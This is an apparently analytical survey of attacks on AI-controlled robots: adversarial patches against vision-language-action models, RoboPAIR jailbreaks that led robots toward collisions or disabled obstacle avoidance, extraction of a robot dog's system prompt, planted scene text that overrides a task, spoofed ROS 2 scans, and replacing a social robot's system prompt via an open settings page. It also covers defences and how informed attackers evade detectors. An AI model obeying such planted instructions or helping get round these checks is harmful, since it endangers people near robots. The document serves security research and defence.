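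According to Fu and colleagues, a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch hides the real arm from the model and serves as a decoy arm. They also tried an ordinary image of a robot arm in the same place, which requires no gradients or surrogate model. The image raised the failure rate of the Spatial version of OpenVLA from 16% to 66% but hardly affected CronusVLA.

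Lu and colleagues' results show that a patch attack works better when the attacker knows the target's training data. Their target was OpenVLA-oft-w, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned by its developers with an improved method on all four LIBERO suites. Without an attack, it succeeded in 98.25% of runs. A patch made using a surrogate trained on one of those suites reduced this to 5.75%, while a patch made using the general OpenVLA model, which was trained on pictures of real robots, reduced it to 40.25%. The paper calls the second case "physical", which refers to the surrogate's training data. The target ran in the simulator in both cases.

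They describe their setting as strict black-box transfer, in which the attacker uses nothing about the target beyond public model names. Yet both surrogates were closely related to the target. One was the general OpenVLA model, from which the target had been fine-tuned. The other, which produced the more damaging patch, was another fine-tuned version of OpenVLA that had trained on some of the same tasks. Under Biggio and Roli's scheme, this attacker has limited knowledge and is therefore gray-box.

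### Querying the target instead

An attacker with no good surrogate can send pictures to the real model. He changes the input slightly, checks whether the resulting action gets worse, and keeps the change if it does. A 50-by-50 patch has 7,500 colour values, so testing them one at a time would take about 7,500 queries to estimate the gradient once. Methods that change many values at once need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate.

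An attacker who can reach the policy server directly may be able to send 7,500 queries in minutes. An attacker who can only watch whether the robot completes its task needs a full run for each query, and at one minute per run, 7,500 runs would take more than five days. The owner would probably notice a robot failing that often. Preparing a transfer attack leaves no such trace, because it can be done without querying the target, as Fu et al. and Lu et al. did with their patches.

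A query budget limits these attempts, but researchers measure it in different units. *AdvNav* (2026) attacks two simulated navigation models and gives every method it compares the same number of queries. *SABER* (2026) rewrites a VLA's instructions, for instance to make the robot take more steps than it needs, and its budget may count edits, calls to an editing tool, or changed characters. An operator can't use a limit on changed characters to work out how many times the attacker would have to run the robot. A threat model should also give that number and describe what the attacker sees after each attempt.

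### Checking the picture against the joints

A patch can't affect the sensors in a robot arm's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a defence based on this. The software uses the joint angles, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then examines the visual encoder's features to find where the model detects an arm, and raises an alarm if the two positions are too far apart.

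The picture is divided into tiles. If $\pi_k$ is the share of arm-like features in tile $k$, and $d_k$ is that tile's distance from the place where the arm should be, the alarm score is

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

When all the arm-like features are in the right place, $D$ is zero. If a patch five tiles away attracts a tenth of them, $D$ is about 1.6, and if it attracts half, about 3.5. After an alarm, the software hides the most suspicious tiles from the encoder one by one until the score falls below the threshold or it has hidden as much as it is allowed to.

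The attacker in this study has a public checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) and data from some robot tasks, but not the target's fine-tuned weights or its task data. Wang and colleagues prepared every patch on LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested it on all four, with OpenVLA and with π0, another open-source VLA. They don't name the checkpoints that served as surrogates. The results for Spatial may therefore come from attacking the same model that the patch was made on, and the other three suites are the safer evidence of transfer. These are the success rates for Fu and colleagues' patch, from 100 runs per suite:

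| Target and suite | No attack, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 78% | 0% | 64% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 68% | 1% | 70% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53% | 7% | 42% |
| π0, Spatial | 95% | 12% | 84% |
| π0, Object | 95% | 25% | 97% |
| π0, Goal | 93% | 40% | 94% |
| π0, Long | 85% | 8% | 82% |

The other six patches they tried on OpenVLA also reduced its success to 10% or less, and the defence restored it to between 45% and 75%. On π0, Lu and colleagues' patch cut success from 95% to 53% on Spatial, where the researchers had prepared it, but hardly transferred to Object, where success stayed at 97%.

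Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold without using any attack data. The alarm detected 97.8% of attacked pictures for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. At 1.7%, a run of 200 pictures would contain about three false alarms. These seem to do little harm, since OpenVLA's success on clean runs was about the same with and without the defence. A camera knocked out of position can also set off the alarm, so an alarm doesn't prove an attack.

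They then ran OpenVLA on a real arm that had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

None of these attackers knew about the defence. In a further test, the attacker knew exactly how the alarm score worked and included it in his objective, with a weight $\lambda$ on staying hidden. When $\lambda$ was small, the patch still disrupted the robot, but the detector caught it. When $\lambda$ was large, the patch was harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise. An attacker who tried to leave the features of the real arm unchanged faced a similar trade-off.

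This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because both tests modified a single older attack and used only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. Wang and colleagues concede that their check would miss a patch that misled the model about an object, such as the duck, without disturbing its view of the arm. They expect that attacker to need detailed knowledge of the task and its objects. The defence therefore relies partly on the attacker not knowing these details, but someone who has watched the robot work for a day may know enough.

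The check also assumes that the joint readings are genuine, which is reasonable against an attacker who uses a printed patch. But if the check runs on the policy server and the readings arrive over the same unprotected link as the pictures, a man-in-the-middle attacker could send joint angles that match his false picture, much as the covert attacker on Smith's canals corrected the sensor readings.

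### White-box and black-box failure rates

One would expect an attacker with the model's weights to do far more damage than one without. In Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), *When Alignment Fails*, the difference is less clear. They attacked a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, with five trials per task, and reported how often it failed, averaged over the four suites:

| Attack | Access | Average failure rate |
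|---|---|---|
| Patch on the robot's arm | White-box | 100% |
| Patch that imitates an object in the scene | White-box | 75.4% |
| Instruction altered using gradients | White-box | 79.2% |
| Random code added to the instruction | Black-box | 82.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) | Black-box | 84.9% |
| Gaussian noise | Black-box | 48.5% |

Two black-box attacks did better than two that used the model's gradients, but the black-box attacks added noise to the whole picture, while the gradient-based ones altered only a small patch. Both the attacker's knowledge and what the attacker could alter ($\mathcal{S}$ in the notation above) differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does suggest that an attacker who can alter every pixel may not need the weights.

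Yan and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who observes the model's outputs. The black-box attacks they ran were fixed noise and fixed text, which don't use those outputs, so their results don't measure how much damage a patient attacker could do by querying the model.

Yan and colleagues also don't report how often the model fails without an attack. Fu and colleagues measured failure rates of 16% to 45% for clean OpenVLA, depending on the suite. On the Goal suite the rate was 24.2%, while Yan and colleagues report 19.05% under Gaussian noise. The two groups may have used different checkpoints, but a 19% failure rate doesn't show that the noise had any effect. *AdvNav* avoids this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the robot completes the same instruction without it.

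### Altered uploads and the target's gradients

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ANNIE* that attackers can alter a robot's pictures inside the camera, in the robot's memory, or on the way to a cloud server over public WiFi. They consider the last the most serious. However, their attack computes the gradient of the robot's own model for each picture it attacks. This requires the model's weights, which an attacker can't get from any position on the network.

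The tests covered two comparatively small models, ACT and Baku, on nine simulated tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it made the robot break a safety rule derived from ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work beside people. For example, the robot might bring a knife too close to a person or move a hot drink too fast. This measures danger better than task failure does, since a robot that stops moving fails its task without hurting anyone. Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the task and the model, and averaged 56%.

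The researchers also tried the attack without the target's weights, using a substitute model they trained themselves. Against ACT, the attack's success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1. In a separate test, an attacker with full access who pushed the robot in random directions also scored 0.1, so it isn't clear that the substitute helped. For the physical demonstration, they altered recorded sequences in advance, rather than intercepting a live upload, and replayed them on a real arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned and moved toward a nearby person.

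An attacker can easily get both the weights and access to the uploads if the operator runs a public checkpoint unchanged over a badly protected link, because anyone on the network can download the same weights. This is much harder if the operator has fine-tuned the model privately, because the attacker would need an insider or a stolen copy as well as a position on the network. The *ANNIE* test with a substitute model suggests that a poor substitute won't work. A more closely related model might work better, as it did for OpenVLA's siblings, but *ANNIE* didn't test one.

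An attacker who did have both could often falsify the server's replies instead, since anyone who can alter uploads can usually alter replies too. This would be easier because a false reply requires no gradient. He might still prefer to alter pictures if he controls only the camera, or if the robot authenticates the server's replies but the server doesn't authenticate the robot's pictures. He would then have to compute each change fast enough to keep up with the robot, which is a little easier if he can leave some pictures unaltered. In one task, the version of *ANNIE* that altered the fewest pictures changed only about one in three and still succeeded every time.

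### Which attacker to test

Security researchers disagree about whether evaluations should include attackers like this one. One side starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning and says researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

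The best argument for assuming that attackers know a defence is that an operator can't measure how secret a design is, or make it secret again after a leak. Wang and colleagues have published their defence, so any attacker can read about it. A detection rate of 97.8% against attackers who haven't read about it could fall sharply as soon as one of them does. If a defence withstands the best attack by someone who knows it, attackers with the same access and less knowledge shouldn't do better.

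Under Kerckhoffs's rule, the key for a robot built on a public model may have to be its fine-tuned weights, since they may be the only secret left. They make a poor key, because Fu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues disabled several models without access to them. Changing the weights would mean training the robot again, and even that might not help if the new model keeps the same visual encoder.

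Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that assumptions about attackers should come from practice. The strongest argument for this view is that attackers usually take the easiest route that works, and operators have limited time and money for defence. If an image of a robot arm makes a policy fail two times in three, few attackers will bother to optimise a patch. If the link is unprotected, they won't need to tamper with images at all. A company that spends its budget on resisting gradient-based attacks while its robot accepts unauthenticated commands is defending against the less likely attack.

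Testing a defence against a fully informed attacker shows whether it can fail, so this is the right way to check a claim that the defence works. An operator deciding what to fix first can test with a realistic attacker instead, to find out which attacks are likely to succeed against a particular robot. Wang and colleagues' detector could pass a test with a fully informed attacker and still be useless to an operator whose attackers alter replies. A secret filter could stop every current attacker but fail once a former employee describes it online.

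The realistic approach has a practical weakness here, because there is little data on how people attack robots that run VLAs. Its assumptions can also become outdated quickly. Before anyone published a capable VLA, an operator could reasonably have ruled out attackers who compute gradients. Yan and colleagues have since run OpenVLA on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and Lu and colleagues have released the code for their attack. An attacker who can print a patch that someone else has optimised may not need to compute anything.

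## Language-model robots attacked at three levels of access

An attacker who can talk to a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language doesn't need a printed patch. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of attack on three systems, one each with white-box, gray-box and black-box access. The paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, and Huang and colleagues use similar categories in their survey.

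### One system for each level

The white-box system was Dolphins, an NVIDIA model whose weights anyone can download. It takes a short driving video and some text, and proposes what the car should do. The researchers tested it on seven recorded clips, without using an actual car.

The gray-box test used a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker could type messages to the planner and had access to the LLM, the system prompt and the system's architecture. The planner couldn't adjust the sensors, bypass the fixed set of commands or control non-learned parts such as the motor controllers, so an attacker working through it couldn't either.

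The black-box system was the Unitree Go2, a robot dog on general sale. It accepted spoken commands and passed them as text to GPT-3.5, with a system prompt that the manufacturer kept private.

RoboPAIR, an automated attack, uses one language model to rewrite a harmful request for up to ten rounds. Other models score whether the target complied and whether the robot could carry out the answer. The researchers compared RoboPAIR with a plain request, two fixed methods that need no automated search, and PAIR, an older attack designed for chatbots. The seven tasks for the two robots included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with a person. The driving model's seven tasks included ignoring a red light and driving through a crowded crossing. Each method had five attempts at each task, or 35 per system.

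| | Dolphins (white-box) | Jackal (gray-box) | Go2 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | A dangerous driving plan | The robot executes actions toward the task | The dog physically does what the attacker asked |
| Plain request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Fixed method: repeated request with less context | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| Fixed method: hand-written template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
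| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

All three systems refused most plain requests, but RoboPAIR succeeded every time. The fixed methods did almost as well, which led Robey and colleagues to ask whether automated attacks on robots are necessary. They suspect the models' safety training fails here because a harmful action often consists of ordinary movements that are dangerous only in certain surroundings.

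### Access to part of the pipeline

The Jackal's attacker had neither GPT-4o's weights nor its training data. In Biggio and Roli's notation, which describes a single model, he knew little more about the planner than any other OpenAI customer. The paper calls him gray-box because he had access to one part of the robot's pipeline, the planner and its instructions, but not to the controllers. Research on chatbots has used the term differently. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a gray-box attacker sees internal signals such as token probabilities.

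The pipeline definition is useful for robots because it names the parts that could still limit the damage after the planner has failed. On the Jackal, these parts didn't prevent any of the 35 RoboPAIR attacks that the researchers scored as successful.

The gray-box definition also mixes the attacker's access with the robot's design. Under it, the LLM has no control over controllers or output filters, but that depends on how engineers built the robot, whoever the attacker is. The Go2's planner could call a function that switches obstacle avoidance on and off. The researchers got the planner to switch it off, after which the robot dog would walk into obstacles. The black-box attacker could therefore disable the kind of safety function that the LLM cannot control under the gray-box definition.

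### What the three results can't show

The last row of the table doesn't establish that access makes no difference, because the researchers changed the robot, the language model and the measure of success along with the level of access. They also gave Dolphins, the driving model, different tasks. If the attack on Dolphins had failed, the cause could have been the model's training, its tasks or the attacker's access.

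The attackers also didn't use most of the access that distinguished them from one another. RoboPAIR works by sending text and reading answers, so the white-box attacker never used Dolphins' weights. An attack that used the weights might have needed fewer attempts or worked on a better-defended model.

The Go2's attacker knew more than the "black-box" label suggests. The researchers first got the robot dog to reveal its system prompt, which listed 24 functions. They then ran RoboPAIR against OpenAI's service with that prompt installed and read the successful requests to the dog through its phone app. By the time of the attack, they had the system prompt and the command set, much like the gray-box attacker, as well as a surrogate for the planner. They were unsure which version of GPT the dog used, so they prepared attacks with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. RoboPAIR succeeded 35 times out of 35 with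 each.

Even in a fair comparison, small differences between the levels would not show up if every level had a perfect score. If the attempts were independent, 35 successes out of 35 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%.

Comparing two attacks on the same robot, the Jackal, is more informative. PAIR succeeded 5 times and RoboPAIR 35 times. RoboPAIR gives the attacking model the robot's command set, and PAIR failed because it misused those commands, so knowing the command set probably explains part of the gain. RoboPAIR also adds examples of harmful actions and a check that the robot can execute the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

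To isolate the effect of access, an evaluator would use the same robot, model, tasks and measure of success throughout, and vary only the attacker's access. The first attacker might have only the robot's voice interface. The second would also have the system prompt and command set, the third would add the rules of any safety filter, and the fourth would add the model's weights, which requires an open model in place of GPT-4o. Every attacker should get the same number of attempts and a method that uses the access available. The tasks also need to be hard enough that the first attacker often fails. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 95% with 80% probability would take roughly 75 independent attempts per level, about twice as many as Robey and colleagues made.

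*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) comes close to this design. It tests RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a robot's plans against three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The researchers ran RoboPAIR against the same guarded robot with increasing access to the guardrail:

| What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
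|---|---|
| The guardrail's inputs and outputs | 2.5% ± 1.2 |
| Also the robot's world model (its internal description of its surroundings) | 2.9% ± 1.2 |
| The guardrail's internal specifications | 3.8% ± 0.7 |
| The internal states of the guardrail and the world model | 5.2% ± 0.7 |

The rate doubled from the first attacker to the last but stayed low. The ranges for neighbouring rows overlap or touch, so only the overall rise is reasonably clear. The attacker who knew the most still used RoboPAIR, and a method designed around the guardrail's internal state might have done better.

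### The robot's internal message bus

Robey and colleagues suggest that gray-box robots may also be vulnerable to a man-in-the-middle attacker who intercepts instructions and sensor readings, but they didn't test such an attack. The attacker could target the link to a remote model, as in the vacuum experiment, or the connections inside the robot.

Many robots run on ROS 2, software that divides the work among separate programs called nodes. The nodes exchange messages on named topics, which together form the robot's internal message bus. A laser scanner's node, for example, publishes distances on one topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Another topic carries speed commands to the motors. Middleware based on a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) lets the nodes find each other and delivers the messages.

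By default, DDS doesn't check a publisher's identity. Dorzhiev notes that most operators keep this default, so a node that joins the network can publish false scans or speed commands. The node might be a compromised program on the robot, a malicious program that someone installed there, or another computer on the network.

Dorzhiev separates three attackers who would be hard to cover with a single gray-box threat model. The first can put text in the robot's surroundings, the second knows the rules of the filter that screens this text, and the third can publish on the bus. None of them has access to the robot's application code, its prompt templates or its connection to the language model.

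### Text in the scene

Dorzhiev's test robot, a simulated TurtleBot3, read labels on objects with its camera and sent the text to an LLM, which chose between two zones. The attack succeeded if the robot drove to the wrong one. Dorzhiev tried one planted text that openly cancelled the task and two that imitated the formatting of trusted instructions, with 100 runs per text on each of five models and no filter:

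| Model | Open override | Imitated formatting, first text | Imitated formatting, second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B (about 4 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The larger models were not reliably safer, so an operator can't count on a bigger model for protection. Two small models never followed the open override, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama followed it every time. The table covers only one or two models of each size, from different developers, so it can't establish how size affects resistance.

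The attack that succeeded 61% of the time had succeeded in all five runs of an earlier test. Dorzhiev therefore recommends at least 100 runs and considers the perfect scores in small studies unreliable. This criticism is fair for a single task in the study by Robey and colleagues, since an attack that works 61% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row. It doesn't overturn their combined result, because 35 successes out of 35 would be almost impossible at that rate.

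Dorzhiev set the models to give nearly the same answer to the same input, so 100 runs with one text show how a model reacts to that text but provide little evidence about how it reacts to others. Some of DeepSeek's apparent resistance came from a slow server. In 15 of the 100 runs with the last text, the answer arrived too late and counted as a failed attack. The attack succeeded in about 72% of the other 85 runs.

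### Knowing the filter's rules

The filter in this study first compares incoming text with a list of suspicious words and patterns. It blocks any message that mentions both zones and sends other suspicious messages to a second language model for a decision. It stopped every attack that used a known pattern.

Dorzhiev then played an attacker who knows the rules, running each of 19 disguised texts 30 times. The robot went to the wrong zone in 58 of the 570 runs, or 10.2%. All 58 successes came from two texts, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30. An attacker who knows the rules would choose one of those two, so his success rate would be close to 100%. The 10.2% mainly reflects how many weak texts Dorzhiev included.

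The second language model checks only the texts that the word list flags. The word list passed every successful text as harmless, so a more accurate second model would not have caught any of them.

It is also unclear how often the filter would block legitimate commands. It blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but each mentioned only one zone. Much of the filter's success against disguised attacks came from its rule against mentioning two zones, which would also block a legitimate request to carry a box from one zone to the other.

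Knowing about this filter helped attackers far more than knowing about RoboGuard did. The robots and tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the two designs may explain why. An attacker who knows a list of forbidden words can rephrase a request to avoid them, while knowing that a guardrail rejects plans that enter a hazardous area is less useful to an attacker who needs the robot to go there.

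### False scans on the bus

Dorzhiev's third attacker published false laser scans. A node on the robot condensed the 360 distances in each scan into a short description of eight directions, which the controller placed in the LLM's system prompt. The text filter examined only the messages that carried labels and speech, so this description bypassed it. In all 90 runs with DeepSeek, the robot made the move the attacker wanted.

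In 60 of these runs, the model reacted sensibly to a false scene by turning away from an obstacle in front or stopping when obstacles seemed to surround the robot. As with an altered request to the vacuum, a better model would have done the same unless it had other evidence. In the remaining 30, the scan showed a clear path ahead and obstacles everywhere else, and the robot stopped although it could have driven on. The simulation had no genuine scanner running, but on a real robot, true scans would keep arriving alongside the false ones. This might make the robot's behaviour less predictable or reveal the attack.

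Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same attacker could take over the motors by publishing speed commands. The attacker might still prefer false scans because, as with altered requests, the result would look like the model's own decision in the log. A monitor that accepts only commands issued by the LLM would also allow the resulting movements.

Dorzhiev's main remedy is SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, which authenticate nodes and can encrypt their messages. This would stop an outsider from publishing scans, but not a compromised node that already has permission, so it would also help to compare each scan with earlier ones and with the camera images.

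### A hostile planner

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) more pessimistically assumes that the attacker completely controls the planner and every unauthenticated input, such as signs, speech and retrieved documents. The attacker may also know how the defence works, but doesn't have the operator's signing key and can't tamper with the motor controllers, the software that estimates the robot's position, or the defence itself.

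Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for number 14, and somebody has put up a sign there redirecting deliveries to number 16. The robot can drive to number 16 without hitting anything, so the new plan passes a collision check. AuthGuard-R adds a check on whether the operator authorised the action.

Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, places, limits and expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it cryptographically. The planner then proposes actions, and other software converts each one into a standard form. The robot executes an action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ only if

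$$a \in \Pi_M(s,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{S}(s,a) = 1$$

Here $\Pi_M(s,t)$ is the set of actions that mission $M$ permits at that moment, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a separate safety check that returns 1 for a safe action. The sign at number 14 can change what the planner proposes, but it can't add number 16 to $\Pi_M$, because a new destination needs a new signature. Ordinary code decides whether an action is allowed, so the attacker has no second language model to mislead.

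Chepuri and Srivastava prove that, if the code checks the mission correctly, an attacker can get an unauthorised action past the authorisation check only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same digest. Cryptographers consider both practically impossible with current methods. The greater risk is that the signed mission permits something the operator didn't intend.

During testing, one mission should have let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the researchers had left out that condition. When an attack led the planner to propose an early return, AuthGuard-R accepted it. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, AuthGuard-R rejected it. They didn't count the original acceptance as a failure of the defence in the published totals.

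In the main experiment, the researchers planted instructions meant to change a mission in one of six ways, such as by substituting another object or expanding the permitted area. They attacked two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, with fixed texts and with an adaptive method that revised its text after each answer. Each combination of planner and attack method had 60 trials. Claude proposed an unauthorised action in 11 trials with fixed texts and 12 with the adaptive method, while Qwen did so in 50 and 36. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. The other 131 trials didn't test the defence because the planner didn't propose an unauthorised action.

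The adaptive method did worse than the fixed texts against Qwen, perhaps because Qwen itself wrote the revisions. A weak attacking model can make a planner look safer than it is. This matters less for AuthGuard-R than for a defence that relies on the planner's judgement, because AuthGuard-R's check doesn't depend on how the attacker persuaded the planner.

In a smaller test, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, making each one physically safe so that a safety check alone would allow it. The safety check allowed all 11, but combining it with AuthGuard-R blocked them all. The combined system also accepted seven legitimate actions, which is too few to show how often it would obstruct normal work. The prototype checked actions in software, without a robot or a simulator.

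Chepuri and Srivastava define black-box, gray-box and white-box attackers against this one system, a comparison missing from the study by Robey and colleagues. The black-box attacker sees the plan and whether the robot carries it out. The gray-box attacker also knows the mission format and the type of defence, and the white-box attacker knows the full policy. But the paper doesn't report results for each level. The planner doesn't receive the signed mission or the detailed reasons for a rejection, so the trials can't show what an attacker could gain from knowing them.

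The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the check. A hostile planner can still keep the robot from working by proposing actions that AuthGuard-R rejects. If false scans mislead the software that estimates the robot's position, the check may approve an action in the wrong room. An attacker who publishes speed commands on the bus bypasses the check. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude that attacker from their proofs and recommend SROS2 to protect the nodes' identities and messages. With the default DDS settings, a delivery robot running AuthGuard-R would reject the planner's proposal to take the parcel to number 16, but it would drive there if another program on the network sent the speed commands.

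## A social robot with an open settings page

RoboPAIR and the planted texts had to get a language model to act against its standing instructions, which is unnecessary for an attacker who can edit those instructions. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) replaced a robot's system prompt through a settings page that required no login.

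Their robot was a Reachy Mini Lite, a small talking desktop robot without arms or legs. Pollen Robotics and Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models, sell it as a kit.

### Robot, host and cloud

The system has three layers. The robot has a camera, microphones, a speaker and motors that move its head. It connects by USB to a host computer, an ordinary Windows 11 PC in the experiment. The host runs a conversation app that stores the robot's settings and keeps a session open with a language model in Hugging Face's cloud.

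The app stores the settings as "personalities", named profiles that each contain a system prompt. When someone applies a personality, the app closes the cloud session and opens a new one with the new prompt. The owner can edit personalities in a browser, through a web service on the host. If the owner starts the app with this option, the service accepts connections from every network the host is on without checking who is connecting. Another device on the same WiFi could save a new personality and apply it.

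For the vacuum robot, $T(g(x))$ stood for the action the robot takes after model $g$ receives request $x$. With the system prompt $s$ written separately, the attack changes the robot's response to every later request $x_k$:

$$T(g(s, x_k)) \;\longrightarrow\; T(g(s', x_k)) \quad \text{for all later } k$$

This attacker can change $s$ once and leave, whereas a man-in-the-middle attacker has to alter each request in transit. Encrypting the link to the cloud doesn't prevent this, because the host itself sends the false prompt $s'$. But the output still depends on $g$, so the attack works only as far as the model follows $s'$.

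The robot's dependence on the cloud does not seem to be what exposed its settings page, although Akingbola and colleagues blame this "mandatory" dependence for putting the host on a shared network. Hackaday's *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* describes a version that runs entirely on local hardware, and its owner could still leave a settings page open to the WiFi. A host also needs only outgoing connections to reach a cloud model, whereas the settings service accepted incoming ones.

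### Eleven prompts and two changes of settings

The researchers first tried to mislead the model through conversation. They wrote 11 prompts by hand in which they claimed a false identity, asked for the system prompt, requested unauthorised tools, tried to bypass safety limits or planted false memories. They then used the settings service to make two changes, one from the host and one from another device on the same network. The robot answered in French after the first change and in Spanish after the second. Each change took less than two seconds.

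| Route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 11 | 0 |
| Settings service, from the host | 1 | 1 |
| Settings service, from another device | 1 | 1 |
| Robot's memory file, written to directly | 4 | 4 |

Akingbola and colleagues warn that these counts are not comparable and that 11 prompts don't prove the model is robust. The prompts weren't a random sample of possible attacks, and an automated search might have found some that the researchers didn't think of. Even with a random sample, zero successes in 11 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. The single successes are better evidence than they look, because the source code contains no check that could stop a second attempt.

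The count of zero successful attacks is also debatable. One prompt asked the robot to remember a false claim that the speaker was an administrator, and the model stored it. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because no unauthorised behaviour followed in that session. Counting the stored claim as a success would change the result to 1 out of 11.

That prompt led the researchers to the memory file. The memory tool's description has an instruction for the model not to save sensitive data, but the tool's code doesn't enforce it. When the researchers called the storage function directly, it accepted a WiFi password, a home address, a diagnosis and part of a card number. They didn't show that an attacker on the WiFi could make the same call.

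A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two routes had different goals. The 11 prompts asked for things the model should refuse, but the other route asked it to speak French, which it has no reason to refuse. The experiment shows that an outsider can replace the robot's instructions, but not that the model would obey harmful ones. A fairer test would be to put the goals of the 11 prompts into the system prompt and count how many the model carried out.

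In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) altered the system prompts of several language models without needing a jailbreak. The models then did worse at mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language tasks. The failures were mostly wrong answers rather than forbidden ones, so the study doesn't establish how a model would treat a dangerous instruction.

However, an attacker may be able to do harm without getting a forbidden answer. Akingbola and colleagues worry about robots in care homes, where residents may trust a physical companion more than a chatbot. A robot whose prompt describes a stranger as a family friend could vouch for him in polite, harmless-looking sentences. The researchers didn't test this kind of attack, or their suggestion that an attacker could use the camera and microphone to spy on a household.

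Akingbola and colleagues write that earlier research on prompt injection assumed a legitimate system prompt. Guo and Cai had already dropped that assumption in a threat model where the attacker reaches the prompt through a software flaw, a tampered library or a man-in-the-middle attack. Akingbola and colleagues add a demonstration on a physical robot that people can buy.

### Where the attacker can be

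Akingbola and colleagues describe three positions for an attacker. The main one is on the same WiFi, where the attacker could be a guest in a home, a student at a college or a visitor to a care home. They tested this position from the second device. Another is a malicious program on the host, which they tested by sending the requests from the host without using real malware. The last is somewhere on the Internet, which they didn't test. They consider it relevant mainly to the full Reachy Mini, which has its own onboard computer, when no firewall protects the robot.

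They also tested a route from the Internet into the local network. They built a web page that, when opened, made the visitor's browser send a false personality to the settings service. The service saved it, but a browser security rule blocked the request to apply it, so the false prompt stayed on the disk unused. It would take effect if the owner later applied it by mistake, but the researchers have no evidence that this happens in ordinary use.

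### The severity score

The researchers rated the main flaw at 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For a flaw whose effects stay under one security authority, as they judged here, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\underbrace{6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]}_{\text{impact}} \;+\; \underbrace{8.22 \cdot V \cdot K \cdot P \cdot U}_{\text{exploitability}}$$

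$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The researchers rated the integrity loss "high" ($I = 0.56$) because the attacker can replace all of the robot's instructions. They rated the other two "none" because they neither read protected data nor showed any disruption beyond the planted prompt. The impact is therefore 3.60.

The attacker has to be on an adjacent network ($V = 0.62$), but the attack is simple ($K = 0.77$), needs no login ($P = 0.85$) and requires nothing from the owner ($U = 0.85$). This makes the exploitability 2.84 and the total 6.44, which rounds up to 6.5.

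The score covers only what the researchers demonstrated. If an attacker could use the new prompt to spy through the camera, the confidentiality rating would also be "high" and the score would rise to 8.1. The paper's warnings about surveillance therefore describe a more serious flaw than the one it rates.

The web-page flaw also scores 6.5, because it has the main flaw's two values swapped: its attacker can be anywhere ($V = 0.85$) but needs someone to open the page ($U = 0.62$). Akingbola and colleagues call their main score conservative because DNS rebinding, an untested browser trick, might also let a web page apply the prompt. But that trick also needs someone to open a page, so the score would stay at 6.5.

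OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026) lists a very different flaw with the same score of 6.5. The bug is in Open WebUI, a chat interface, and lets logged-in users read a system prompt but not change it.

### Attacker knowledge and tester knowledge

Akingbola and colleagues place their attacker outside the usual white-box, gray-box and black-box scale because he never queries the language model. They call him black-box with respect to the settings service, since he has no password, no source code at the time of the attack and no earlier contact with the robot. But they call their own method gray-box, because they first scanned the network from outside, as an attacker would, and then read the source code to find the cause.

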